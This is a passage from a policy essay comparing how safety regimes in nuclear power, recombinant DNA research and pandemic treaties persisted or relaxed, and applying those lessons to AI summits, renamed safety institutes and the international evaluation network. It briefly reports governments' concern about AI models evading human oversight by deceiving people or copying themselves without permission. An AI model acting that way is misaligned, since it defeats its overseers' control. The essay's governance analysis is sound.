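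Unplanned outages are also an imperfect guide to the risk of a disaster. In the years around the accident, the other reactor at Three Mile Island, run by the same company, had the lowest outage risk of all 47 reactors.

INPO's share of the improvement is harder to determine. Every utility joined within about a year, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC was also demanding better training and control rooms, inspecting plants more often and keeping some of them shut for years. David and colleagues say the NRC led the safety efforts. Benson (2022) finds in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* that the regulatory burden began to rise sharply around 1970, so some of the later gains may come from rules older than INPO.

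American reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and 91% of it in 2010. Taylor and Wolak consider INPO a major factor in this increase but list several others. Companies that were good at running reactors took over more of them, and the number of operators fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. Some states also began to reward utilities for keeping their reactors running.

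After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care, which is roughly comparable to INPO. It could expel members but relied mostly on peer pressure. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports Andrew King's finding that after the programme began, an accident at one company did less damage to other companies' share prices. But the programme did not improve its members' performance. If peer pressure achieved so little there, INPO's links to an insurer and a regulator were probably essential.

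INPO may have lasted partly because it pays for itself. In 2010 it cost the utilities $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor. One of its executives said this year that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. INPO would therefore cover its costs by preventing one scram per reactor every ten years. Even a utility that had stopped worrying about meltdowns would still have a financial reason to stay.

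### WANO

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, showed that an accident at one plant could also hurt operators in other countries. It strengthened opposition to nuclear power far beyond the Soviet Union, and Italians voted the next year to move away from nuclear power. In May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO).

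Every country with a commercial nuclear plant has operators in WANO. According to WANO's *Our history*, the association has more than 120 members with over 430 reactors, and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. Rivals could join without giving up much, because advice on running a civilian power plant reveals few military secrets. Like the agreements between the American and Soviet navies, WANO did not limit any country's power.

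WANO borrowed INPO's peer inspections but had little means of enforcing what the inspectors recommended. At first the inspections were voluntary. No regulator had authority over all the members, and no insurer covered them all, so WANO could not use higher premiums to penalize a bad report. Embarrassment also works less well on the head of a state-owned company who answers mainly to a minister at home.

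In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. WANO had concentrated on helping operators prevent accidents and had largely left plant design and emergency planning to national authorities. But a major cause of the accident was a plant design that left it exposed to a large tsunami. At a meeting in Shenzhen that October, WANO's members agreed to extend its work to emergency preparedness, managing severe accidents and some aspects of design. They also agreed to have each plant inspected at least every four years instead of every six. In 2012, Japan's nuclear industry founded its own national body, modeled partly on INPO.

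These changes made WANO's inspections more thorough and frequent, but WANO still can't raise a member's insurance premiums or get its plant closed. It is hard to tell how much safer WANO has made the world's reactors, because its reports are confidential and many governments tightened their own rules after Fukushima.

### Secrecy and capture

INPO's critics object that people who live near a reactor can't find out its grade. The campaign group Public Citizen sued for INPO reports held by the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them confidential. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, argued that secrecy makes discussions with plant owners more candid. The timid reports that Rees read support this. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking INPO's work, and some of the evidence that plants have improved comes from an index that INPO compiles itself.

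A second criticism is that the industry controls its own inspector. INPO's founders considered choosing its board from outside the industry but decided that utilities would then not accept its authority. The board is mostly utility chief executives, and a separate council of outside experts gives advice. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The usual reply is that utilities don't want to protect a dangerous plant, because an accident there would hurt them all.

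This reply works when utilities and the public want the same thing, but they don't always. After Fukushima, American owners spent many millions of dollars on portable pumps and generators that could keep a reactor's core cool in an emergency. They spent nothing on filters that would reduce the harm to the public once a reactor was lost, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*. The pumps might save the owners a valuable reactor, while filters would mostly protect other people. A similar body for AI might work hard to prevent failures that embarrass its members and neglect those that mainly harm outsiders.

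Inspectors can also become complacent. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it.

INPO now has to win over companies with no experience of Three Mile Island. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. INPO was in talks with many other newcomers, most of which had not yet built a reactor, so they may still join.

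The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. But if Rees and Gunningham are right that this culture depends partly on fear of the NRC, fewer inspections may weaken it.

### What competing AI companies may lack

In 1979, most American utilities were regional monopolies, and state regulators set their prices. President Carter urged those regulators to let utilities promptly recover the cost of safety improvements, so customers could pay for much of the work. By contrast, an AI company that spends heavily on safety may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

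Monopoly may matter more for starting such a body than for keeping it going. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies whose prices the states did not regulate. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect. Neither study suggests that competition made reactors more dangerous. However, these companies all sell the same product, electricity, so a visiting inspector learns little that would help a competitor win customers.

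AI inspectors on loan from a competitor could learn a lot about the company they inspect. The oil spill commission foresaw this problem in offshore drilling, where companies use a wide range of technology and guard it closely. It also warned that joint safety work might expose companies to antitrust claims. The commission still recommended a body like INPO, but insisted that it be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. In 2011 the industry created its Center for Offshore Safety inside that institute.

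Nuclear inspectors also know what a well-run plant looks like, because reactors of a few familiar designs have operated for decades. AI developers change their methods every few months, so an inspector who can check whether a company follows its own procedures might still not know whether those procedures are any good.

AI companies have no equivalent of NEIL either. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, wrote in December 2025 that the available policies covered only small and medium-sized accidents. Trout proposes a law requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual they would own together. Companies are unlikely to do this voluntarily, since overconfident ones tend to buy too little insurance. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, may be a beginning of self-policing but has a very long way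 to go before it resembles INPO.

Frontier AI developers have one advantage, since there are far fewer of them than there were nuclear utilities in 1979. But it isn't clear that an accident at one AI company would threaten the others. The utilities feared that the country would give up nuclear power after another accident. Taylor and Wolak point out that banks had no such fear before the 2008 financial crisis, because people regard finance as essential to the economy. If governments come to see frontier AI in the same way, an accident at one company might send its customers to the others, which would then have little reason to police each other.

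## Biological risks, where controls were relaxed and a treaty outlived the alarm

Nuclear utilities still inspect one another because a reactor can still melt down. Molecular biologists, by contrast, restricted their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, in the 1970s and then loosened the rules as the danger came to look much smaller than they had feared. Governments have no similar reason to relax about pandemics, since nobody has shown that another one is unlikely, yet the treaty they began negotiating during COVID-19 is still unfinished five years later.

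### The moratorium and Asilomar

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting open a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA) and inserting a gene from another organism. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. Researchers mostly used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that the biochemist Paul Berg put off an experiment with genes from a tumour virus after a colleague warned that they might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers.

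In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had pioneered recombinant DNA techniques. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the group admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It wanted the pause to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, for a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write rules. According to the National Library of Medicine, every laboratory observed the moratorium.

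The following February, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of precaution, from ordinary hospital laboratory practice to airlocks and compulsory showers. They wanted precautions to be strictest at the start, and expected to tighten or relax them with experience. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, still had to wait.

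They also listed unknowns, including how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab and whether foreign DNA would help or harm them. Molecular biologists did not normally study these questions, so they would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

### How the American rules froze

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines combined four levels of physical containment with three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive. NIH could cut off funding to anyone who broke the rules. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, and most companies chose to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

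In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, writes that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. Their drafters had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could start an epidemic. NIH had promised frequent revisions but had set no procedure for making them. The rules hardly changed for two and a half years, while the science advanced.

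In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, argues that the lack of a procedure made proposals for change look like violations of the code. In May 1977 Friends of the Earth sued to stop all of the research, and opponents filed a second lawsuit to block an NIH experiment that would measure the risk. The government won the second case in March 1978. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

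The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, handled the question better. It suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied them. The board's members, who included a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA when they started. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the work proceed under NIH's rules with a few additions.

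### What evidence justified relaxing them

In June 1977, experts on infection met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, reports a consensus that the strain is harmless and that inserting foreign DNA can't turn it into a pathogen. Fredrickson reports a narrower judgment, that K-12 was unlikely to become an *epidemic* pathogen. The difference matters to laboratory workers, since a bacterium could make one of them ill without spreading to others.

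Virologists met in Ascot, England, the next January. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, NIH used their recommendations in its revised guidelines of December 1978, which shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. The revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the experiments that seemed least hazardous.

The results of the experiment that the lawsuit had tried to stop were published in March 1979, three months after the revision. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues had put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and given the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The first large relaxation had therefore rested on expert judgment and safer strains of bacteria, and a direct test supported it only afterwards. NIH did not adopt a full programme of risk experiments until that September.

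Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm. The original precautions don't fully explain this record, because NIH had loosened them about every three months. Each year without an accident therefore tested weaker rules than the year before.

### Gene therapy and the end of the committee

The committee had largely finished its original job by 1982. Some of Asilomar's organisers had already proposed abolishing it and making the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's chair, the former congressman Ray Thornton, relaxed the rules further but kept the committee, partly because it reassured the public.

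The committee soon found new work. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at UCLA, used recombinant DNA without permission on two patients with an inherited blood disease, and NIH restricted his grants. A presidential commission suggested in 1982 that the committee might review attempts to put new genes into people. The committee agreed, and in 1990 NIH researchers carried out the first authorised experiment of this kind. In Wallander's terms, a public procedure for reviewing risky experiments turned out to be a general asset.

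The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) meanwhile built its own expertise in gene therapy. NIH's director tried to abolish the committee in 1996, but backed down after scientific societies and others objected. One argument for keeping it was that it met in public, whereas the FDA reviewed experiments in private. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial, which gave the committee's supporters another argument. NIH ended the committee's reviews in 2019, saying they duplicated the FDA's, and replaced it with a committee that advises on new biotechnologies in general. The guidelines and the local safety committees at universities stayed in place.

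### Learning or self-protection?

Walters considers all this a success. The scientists raised the alarm before anyone had been hurt, when nobody had a firm basis for estimating the risk, and the precautions delayed research by two or three years at most. Other industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. The reassurance came largely from people outside molecular biology who knew more about infection than the scientists who had raised the alarm, which also counts in those scientists' favour.

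Critics say scientists kept control of the question. Wright's *Molecular Politics* describes a contest among interest groups over a technology with great commercial promise. In Wright's account, much scientific uncertainty remained when governments dismantled most of the controls, so the evidence alone can't explain why they did it. Some strong facts support the critics. NIH funded the research it was policing. Its committee began as 14 scientists and added two lay members in 1976. It became broadly representative only with the 1978 revision, when it grew to 25 members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health. Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills in Congress.

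Asilomar's organisers had also limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons. Evidence that K-12 is harmless can't settle what to do about someone who deliberately makes a pathogen more dangerous. That question came up again in 2011, when two laboratories modified bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets.

The scientists appear to have been right about the narrow question of accidents with harmless bacteria, but it is less clear that their process would have worked if they had been wrong. The general changes that Talbot lists between 1978 and 1982 all loosened the rules, so we never learned how readily the committee would have tightened them against the interests of the people it regulated.

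### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, while COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a day, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a treaty on preventing and responding to pandemics. WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, and the negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted the agreement on May 20, 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted in favour and none against, with 11 abstaining.

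The negotiators had weakened the treaty during the talks. An early draft called on governments to support temporary waivers of intellectual property rights during a pandemic, so that more factories could make vaccines. The final text relies on companies to share technology willingly, on terms they accept. It also states that WHO can't order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the last stage of the talks, defended the result as "better" than nothing and something to build on.

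The hardest part was left to an annex that was still to be written. The annex is supposed to create a system in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get a fair share of the resulting products in return. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as donations.

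Negotiators of the Partial Test Ban Treaty also left their hardest problem for later, but that treaty still took effect. Governments have adopted the Pandemic Agreement, but it doesn't bind any of them yet. It can't open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

### Where the annex stands

The annex was due in May 2026, but that month the Assembly gave negotiators another year. They met again from November 2 to 13 but only reaffirmed their commitment to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

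*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing proposals. African governments want countries or regions to keep control of their samples and data, and want manufacturers to sign binding contracts before they get access. The European Union would build on existing laboratories and databases, with several routes of access and more flexible obligations. It worries that strict contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow science and drive users to get their data elsewhere. Both sides agree on a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and on some form of binding contract.

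Fading alarm is only one possible reason for the deadlock. Poorer countries waited months for COVID-19 vaccines while richer ones stocked up, and they don't want to hand over samples again without a guarantee. In *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, Cullinan (2026) quotes Pakistan's representative at the November meeting as saying that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". This dispute over who gets what would have been difficult even in 2021.

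Still, a government that expected a pandemic next year would have a strong reason to avoid delay. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates in September saw no reason to rush, given how much was at stake. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' position, and their patience may be a bargaining tactic. But delay does harm whatever the motive, because long talks, Amprou warned, lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the beginning. She herself has returned to help lead the talks.

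The American withdrawal from WHO made all of this harder. President Trump ordered it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and told American officials to stop negotiating the agreement. The withdrawal took effect a year later. He cited WHO's handling of COVID-19, its vulnerability to political pressure and the size of American payments, and did not claim that pandemics had become less likely. WHO lost its largest donor and cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. Amprou lists the withdrawal among the geopolitical tensions that repeatedly disrupted the talks. The other countries still adopted the agreement four months after Trump's order, so the agreement didn't depend on American leadership as much as NATO did. A sharing system will be worth less without the country with the largest drug industry, although American companies might still sign contracts with WHO.

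### Telling the two kinds of fading apart

It is easy to say in hindsight that the biologists were right to relax controls, but an observer in 1978 had to judge by the evidence available then. Four questions would have helped, and they also apply to pandemics today.

| Question | Recombinant DNA, about 1982 | Pandemics, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone looked for the danger in a way that could have found it? | Yes, in experiments on animals and reviews by infection experts | Yes, and nobody has found that new pandemics have become unlikely |
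| Did precautions fall only where the evidence was reassuring? | Mostly. NIH still required approval for some experiments | No. The delay affects every pathogen the treaty would cover |
| Do people who gain nothing from relaxing agree with it? | Some did, including Cambridge's board of residents | Few argue that the danger has passed, and WHO still warns of it |
| Could members restore the precautions quickly? | Yes, through a procedure they used every few months | No. The treaty is not yet in force |

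The first question matters most. A government that has stopped worrying should be able to name what it learned. For recombinant DNA, it could cite the Falmouth conference, the safer strains and, a little later, the mouse experiments. By this standard, NIH relaxed its controls in December 1978 slightly before it had enough evidence, but it had strong evidence by 1982.

The world now knows how to develop a vaccine in under a year. That justifies fearing the next pandemic somewhat less, but not delaying this treaty, because fast vaccine development depends on getting the pathogen's genetic sequence quickly, which the annex is meant to ensure. Public attention to COVID-19 has followed something like the issue-attention cycle, without any corresponding change in the pathogens.

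The test works less well if the people who want to relax the rules also control the evidence. NIH at least published thousands of pages of documents and let outsiders comment. If only an AI company could test its models, and it kept the results private, an observer could not answer even the first question.

### A review rule tied to evidence

The biologists gradually came close to a good rule. The 1974 letter named conditions for ending the pause, and the Asilomar conference matched precautions to estimated risk. After 1978, anyone could propose a change to NIH's guidelines. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a public meeting, the committee voted, and an official announced the decision. Fredrickson notes that the new rules even allowed for their own elimination once nobody needed them.

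They never settled beforehand which results would lead to which changes. A rule that did so might work like this:

- When members adopt a restriction, they write down which findings would loosen it and which would tighten it.
- They pay for the tests at the same time, and have people with no stake in the answer run them.
- They review the restriction on fixed dates and publish their reasons even if they change nothing.
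- They decide what happens if the tests aren't finished by the review date.

The last item is the hardest to get right. If a restriction stays until someone proves the activity safe, the restriction's supporters have a reason to block the tests, as the plaintiffs tried to do in 1977. If it lapses unless someone proves the activity dangerous, developers have a reason not to run them. Independent testers with guaranteed funding and access would reduce both problems. So would a short extension that members could renew only by explaining why the tests were late.

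Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI. K-12 stayed much the same for decades, so what researchers learned about it in 1977 was still true in 1982. A developer may replace its best model within months, and a reassuring result for the old model is weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe. Members would need to tie each finding to a particular model or level of capability, and repeat the tests whenever a developer went beyond it.

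## AI summits and safety institutes from Bletchley to New Delhi

Biologists relaxed their controls after experts had looked for the danger and found little, but governments stopped warning about an AI catastrophe without any such finding. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. By the end of February 2026, 26 of those countries and the EU had endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", although models had become much more capable. The British and American AI safety institutes and the international network they belong to also dropped "safety" from their names, but much of their technical work continued.

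### What governments signed

Joint statements are an imperfect measure of perceived threat. The host chooses the theme, every signatory has to accept the wording, and signing requires little of a government. But diplomats bargain over these texts, so if a danger drops out of one, either somebody wanted it removed or nobody cared enough to keep it in.

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. The governments at the AI Safety Summit (2023) declared that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They said such harm could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for loss of control. The United States and China both signed the declaration. The signatories committed only to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, making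 their own national policies and supporting a research network.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU used the milder word "severe" but were far more specific about what they feared. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. MLex (2024) reported that China attended but did not join the agreement.

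The Seoul ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. This was probably the most useful promise from any of the summits, because groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's games cooperated far better when they knew where the danger began.

France hosted that next summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes a deliberate turn from risk towards optimism and investment. Britain had limited its summit to 100 people from about 30 countries. France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, and announced that it had secured more than €109 billion of investment in AI. In their statement, participants in the AI Action Summit (2025) set out to "bridge digital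 divides" and speed up sustainable development. They still wanted AI to be "safe", but the concrete actions that CSIS lists concerned public-interest AI, the environment and the effect of AI on jobs, and included no thresholds for severe risk. China signed the statement this time, but the United States and Britain refused.

Both returned for the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) deals mostly with access to AI, skills, energy and scientific research. In the section closest to safety, the signatories endorsed security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as producing more in investment than in binding commitments.

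| Summit | Strongest wording about danger | Endorsed by | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | "severe risks", including evasion of human oversight | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | A call for AI to be "safe" and "secure and trustworthy" | 61 countries and regional blocs | No | No | Yes |
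| New Delhi, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last figure comes from IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), which counted three late endorsements. The two texts that covered danger most fully had the fewest signatories, so the rise in signatories is not evidence of growing cooperation on safety.

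### Why the wording changed

Some of the change comes from who hosted and who was invited. Britain wanted a summit about safety and invited countries with advanced AI industries, while France wanted to attract investors. Many of the countries at the New Delhi summit have no frontier developers and worry more about being left out.

Changes in attendance don't fully explain why the New Delhi text left out the Bletchley warning. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Turkey endorsed the new text. These governments had stopped insisting on the warning, although signing a text without it didn't mean renouncing it.

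The leaders who changed the subject from safety to growth had no good reason to think that the danger had shrunk. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the capabilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months. There is also little sign that successful safeguards had made anyone complacent, since these leaders talked about growth and not about a good safety record.

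The biggest change was in Washington. The Biden administration had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, but by the Paris summit Donald Trump had been president for three weeks. His vice president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and added that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in The Spectator).

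The change in the American position is mostly a change in priorities. Vance could think growth mattered more without believing that AI was harmless. But he also called earlier conferences "too risk averse", which suggests that he saw less danger than his predecessors had. The position changed because an election replaced the officials, so no particular official had to change their mind. This is closer to Walt's point that an alliance can weaken when new leaders come to power. Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which the same public gradually loses interest, describes it poorly.

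Vance promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips, and warned that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. Concern had shifted from a danger that countries shared to the threat from an adversary. An American official who feared falling behind China would see a safety agreement as a possible handicap, even if they also feared accidents.

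The American government declined to explain its refusal to sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that the government disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of these objections concerned safety, but the statement contained little about safety.

Britain gave almost the opposite reason. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Taken at face value, Britain was complaining that other governments were not worried enough, which fits none of the routes by which concern falls. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans.

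Britain's explanation for its refusal is less convincing because it endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. That declaration contains even less on national security, and the main difference was that the United States had endorsed it too. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, finds that the government put aside its promised AI regulation and concentrated on attracting American investment. The refusal may therefore have reflected changed priorities, although by 2026 ministers may just have decided that summit declarations weren't worth a quarrel with India.

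In continental Europe, fading attention and changed priorities are hard to separate. President Macron defended regulation in Paris, but he spoke more about investment and France's plentiful nuclear power. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented plans for €200 billion of public and private investment. Chatham House attributes the EU's shift towards "competitiveness" to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worry about slow growth. This resembles the stage in Downs's cycle when people realise what solving the problem would cost. Specialists remained interested, however. About 100 side events accompanied the summit, and CSIS notes that some focused on loss of control, which leaders largely left out of their speeches.

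### New names for the institutes

Three days after the Paris summit closed, Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

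Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the explicit exclusion of bias, which he feared would leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

Loss of control matters more for catastrophic risk, and a focus on "security" could easily leave it out. Kyle's letter to parliament ten days later suggests that he wanted the institute to keep working on it. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that Britain must not ignore them. The name change therefore narrowed the institute's remit by dropping some less catastrophic risks. It may also have protected the remaining work, since a government that wants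 growth can more easily defend spending on security than on safety, a word that Vance had just mocked.

The American change went further. In June 2025, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave the centre several jobs:

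- to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors in the latter
- to help industry develop voluntary standards
- to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments

The testing of models for dangerous knowledge survived. MacKenzie, writing for an American advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name. But the list does not mention loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" would make it harder to justify work on a danger that has not yet appeared. The centre also gained two tasks that treat other countries as rivals. Wallander would see this as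 members putting a general asset, a team that can test models, to a new use. Here the new use partly conflicts with the old one, because a body that represents the United States against foreign regulation is an awkward partner in setting international safety rules.

The rebranding was not universal. Australia, Canada and Singapore still call their bodies AI safety institutes.

### From a safety network to a measurement network

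The AI Seoul Summit led the institutes to begin cooperating formally. Leaders of ten countries and the EU backed joint work on the science of AI safety in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States as members.

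In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a "re-focus" reflecting long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treat the renaming as part of a trend.

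All ten members stayed, including the United States, whose new government had just rejected the vocabulary on which the network was founded. CAISI even hosted the San Diego meeting. The government was apparently happy to claim the project as its own. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, credits the centre in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before the centre had its present name.

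CAISI gave new reasons for taking part in the network. According to NIST, it wants the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's own documents instead emphasise trust and confident adoption of AI. Because members can take part for different reasons, the network doesn't depend on them all fearing the same thing, which makes it sturdier. But members will also find it harder to agree on anything that serves only one of those reasons.

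### What the network does now

The network has tested models jointly. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The United States is the only member of the network missing from the department's list of participants.

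The department first published its page in February 2025, ten months before the network changed its name, so this exercise isn't evidence that joint testing continued afterwards. In two accounts of the network's later work, Britain's institute describes workshops, papers and guidance, but no new joint test. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, the network's visible work moved from collaboration towards coordination. But members may be testing models together without publishing the results. Canada's institute has advised evaluators to withhold sensitive details, such as those about biological and nuclear hazards.

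The network's first product under its new name was a list of principles in February 2026. Members agreed that evaluators should set clear objectives, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, report how uncertain their results are, and test in different languages. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they left open other matters, including whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", a theory of how what is being measured could lead to real-world harm. Some participants pointed out that not every evaluation is about risk, an objection that probably would not have come up when the body was founded as a network of safety institutes.

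Then, in July 2026, members met in Seoul beside a major machine learning conference and completed their first best-practice guide. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades a model's answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) takes outside evaluators through the work in order:

1. Decide why the test is needed, and define exactly what it should measure.
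2. Choose existing tests that measure it. A test is no use for comparing strong models if they all score near the top, and may mislead if a model saw the questions in training.
3. Fix the procedure, including the prompts and the grading rules, and check the automated grader against human judgement.
4. Try to bring out the model's best performance, if the aim is to learn what it can do.
5. Run the test, keep records and look for errors.

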